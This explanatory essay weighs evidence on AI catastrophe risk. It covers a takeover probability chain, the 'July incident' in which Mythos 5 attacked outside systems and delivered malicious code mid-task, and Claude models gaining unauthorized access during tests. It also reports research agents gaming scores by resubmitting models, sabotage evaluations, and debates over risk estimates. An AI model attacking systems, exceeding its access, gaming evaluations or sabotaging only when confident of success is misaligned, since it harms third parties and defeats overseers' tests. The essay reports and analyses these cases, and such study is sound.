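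Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover requires four things: capable systems pursue goals past the limits people set, they are able to do enormous damage, nobody manages to stop them, and the result is permanent. If each has a 50% probability given the ones before it, the probability of a takeover is about 6%. If the July incident raises the first probability to 70%, the total rises to about 9%. That is a substantial change, but the other three steps are as uncertain as before.

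The incident also led the institute to stop leaving the internet connected as standard practice and to improve its monitoring. A small failure that frightens people into being careful can lower the risk, even though it is also evidence that the risk was higher than they thought.

The incident is evidence for Leben's Catastrophe α, because a model is more likely to attack strangers to finish a task if advanced AI is hard to control. It barely changes the probability of Catastrophe β, because such an attack is about equally likely whether or not humanity will one day need superintelligence to survive. If the two catastrophes were equally probable before the incident, α is now more probable. This is a reason to be careful with AI in general, but it doesn't show that any particular precaution works.

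Other records show that incidents this serious have been rare so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Fewer than 2% of those transcripts showed any sign of an internet connection, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which models misbehave when they have the opportunity.

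### Whether safety methods work

The July incident provides a list of things to fix but no other evidence about safety work itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) come closer to providing such evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to work as safety researchers and reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

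For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the model's scores on three to five public tests, and then tried again. The agents saw the scores but never the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result.

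According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behavior. On lying, the agents closed 85% on average, while the ideas of six experienced researchers closed 20%. Twenty-eight human researchers took part, each with up to eight hours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors that people worked on. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

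More importantly, the methods also raised scores for all ten behaviors on tests that the agents had not been optimizing. We would have little reason to expect this if the training had only taught the models to pass particular tests. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is fairly good evidence that people can reduce bad behavior that they know how to measure.

It had side effects that the checks were too coarse to catch. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but they used so few questions that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The paper reports no methods from these attempts.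 *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post with three case studies from Arcadia Impact, adds that people who read the long logs of such agents often misunderstand what happened.

The July incident suggests a more serious gap. Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when asked about the attack, then attacked anyway in the middle of a long task. A method that improves answers to questions could therefore fail to fix this kind of failure. Chen and colleagues also ran simulated conversations of at most five turns in which another AI tried to provoke the behavior. They say that harder failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days, and that they didn't check whether the improvements survive further training.

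Nobody knows how much lowering a small model's score for lying reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The effect could be negative, since well-behaved models sell better and, as with RLHF, this may speed up AI development. But the experiment shows that one of the steps from safety research to safety can work, which a skeptic who expects nothing from the field would not predict.

### Whether experts can tell good work from bad

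Chen and colleagues chose problems with a clear score. Much safety work has no such score, so funders have to rely on the opinions of people who know the field. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much such people agree. They asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

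Their first impressions agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among ratings given with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident rater had seen a clear difference in quality. They estimate that other researchers would match the rater's choice on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model matched it 60% of the time.

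The 77% figure therefore applies to the easy cases. Even when agreement is low, though, a researcher's judgment can still be useful evidence. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers make their mistakes independently. If each is right 62% of the time, they agree 53% of the time, and if each is right 87% of the time, they agree 77% of the time. At 53% agreement, a single researcher's first impression would have a likelihood ratio of about 62 to 38, slightly better than the 3 to 2 in the earlier example. This estimate is optimistic, because 53% is close enough to 50% that chance might explain it, and researchers who share a mistake will agree without being right.

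These figures can be applied to the funder from the earlier example, who faces 30 projects that each cause 2,000 deaths and 70 that each save 500 lives. Suppose researchers can spot harmful projects as well as they can spot weak proposals. If the funder relied on quick judgments that are right 62% of the time, 21% of the selected projects would be harmful, and the average one would cause a net loss of about 20 lives. With careful judgments that are right 87% of the time, the harmful share would fall to 6%, and the average project would save 350 lives. Whether safety work is worth funding could therefore depend on how carefully projects are judged.

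But *TASTE* asked which of two proposals was better, not whether either might do harm. People may be worse at judging harm, because it usually comes through what companies and governments do later. Baig and colleagues found that the most common reason raters disagreed (23% of disagreements) was that they had different expectations about matters of fact, such as whether a technique would keep working in new situations. A further 21% were about how to weigh importance against novelty and the chance of success, and 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

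In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader calculated that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the conversation with their partner. The schedule in the paper confirms this. A foundation deciding on a large grant can take weeks, so its judgment should be better than the raters', although more time won't settle a disagreement about how future AI will behave.

### Evidence from people who are already worried

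Most people who look for dangerous behavior in AI do so because they expect to find it. Anthropic says one of its 2026 reports covers the behaviors it discovers when it actively looks for them. If researchers keep looking until something goes wrong, we would expect them to find something wrong whether or not AI is dangerous.

The strength of evidence from testing depends on what researchers publish. Suppose a fairly safe model misbehaves in 1% of test scenarios and a dangerous one in 3%. If a team tries 500 scenarios, the chance of at least one failure is above 99% for both models, so a report that the model "can" misbehave has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. But the team should expect about 5 failures from the safe model and 15 from the dangerous one, so the number of failures is strong evidence. A striking anecdote is therefore weak evidence, and a failure rate is much stronger,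 especially if the team chose the scenarios in advance.

By this standard the July test is better evidence than most. The institute was measuring hacking ability, not looking for dishonesty, and opened an investigation because its security staff noticed strange traffic. It then published rates for eight models, two of which were zero. It also publishes reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. UK AISI adds that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

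This last caution is sensible, but a worried researcher could abuse it. If bad behavior is evidence of danger and good behavior is evidence that the model is hiding something, no test can lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Good behavior has to be some evidence of safety, even if it counts for less than bad behavior does. Companies that sell AI, meanwhile, have commercial reasons to find no danger, though Anthropic published an unflattering account of its own model.

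### Whether the results carry over

The models that Chen and colleagues trained had 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the leading systems. To address this, they applied the same approach to two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, where it reduced all ten behaviors together. They also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

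Those results are encouraging, although the scores come from Anthropic's own audits. The table of attack rates gives a reason for doubt, because more capable models often attacked more. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs and the more capable Mythos 5 in 60%, and the rate also rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think this is partly because practical obstacles stopped the weaker models. A safety method can therefore look successful on a model that can't do much harm and then fail on one that can. But Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 rarely attack, which is equally clear evidence that a capable model can behave well, if their good conduct doesn't depend on recognizing the test.

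### Evidence for the other side

Critics also have evidence, and it belongs in the same calculation. The case that RLHF helped to start a race is better documented than many of the benefits that advocates claim for safety research, and the deaths that a long delay would allow are a matter of public record. An observation that is more likely if the work harms than if it helps has a likelihood ratio below 1, and a ratio of 2 to 3 cancels one of 3 to 2.

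The evidence about RLHF counts against work that makes products more attractive, but it has little bearing on research into detecting a model that lies to its testers. The size of the harm matters too. If a project would do twice as much damage when it backfires as good when it works, the odds that it helps have to be better than 2 to 1, and reaching those odds takes two independent observations of the kind in the table.

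### Whether the probabilities are any use to governments

Some critics think evidence can't produce usable numbers here. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and that these estimates have none.

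They consider three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can count past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to use. Scientists can sometimes calculate a probability from a well-tested theory, but no such theory predicts how advanced AI will behave. This leaves the personal judgment of experts and forecasters. A forecaster's record on elections or prices doesn't show skill at judging rare events without precedent, and nobody can check afterward whether 1% was a better estimate than 0.01%.

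The wide disagreement among experts, superforecasters and prominent individuals supports Narayanan and Kapoor. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates of the risk, even if it turned out to be negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to make matters worse.

One reply is that a government can't avoid judging how large the risk is. If it refuses to spend a billion dollars on a precaution, it is treating the risk as too small to justify the price. But it doesn't always need a precise figure. Suppose a measure would remove a thousandth of the risk to 8 billion people, and the same money would save 1,000 lives elsewhere. The measure is the better choice at any risk above about one in 8,000. It saves 800,000 lives on average if the risk is 10% and 80,000 if the risk is 1%, so officials who hold those two estimates should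 make the same decision.

The reply is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look, because the thousandth is also a guess, and probably a worse one. There are at least surveys about the danger, but for most precautions nobody has even a rough estimate of how much they would reduce it, or firm evidence that they would reduce it at all. If a treaty or a licensing law might raise the risk as easily as lower it, agreeing on the 10% doesn't help.

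This difficulty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor as well. When they say that restricting AI would make a catastrophe more likely, they are comparing probabilities, and if the probabilities are as unreliable as they argue, that claim needs evidence of its own. Their preference for measures that are useful in any case doesn't depend on that claim. Testing models before release, reporting incidents such as the one in July and securing important software would help even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. A pause on AI development, however, would certainly cause large losses, so a government can justify it only by claiming to know roughly how large the danger is and that a pause would reduce it.
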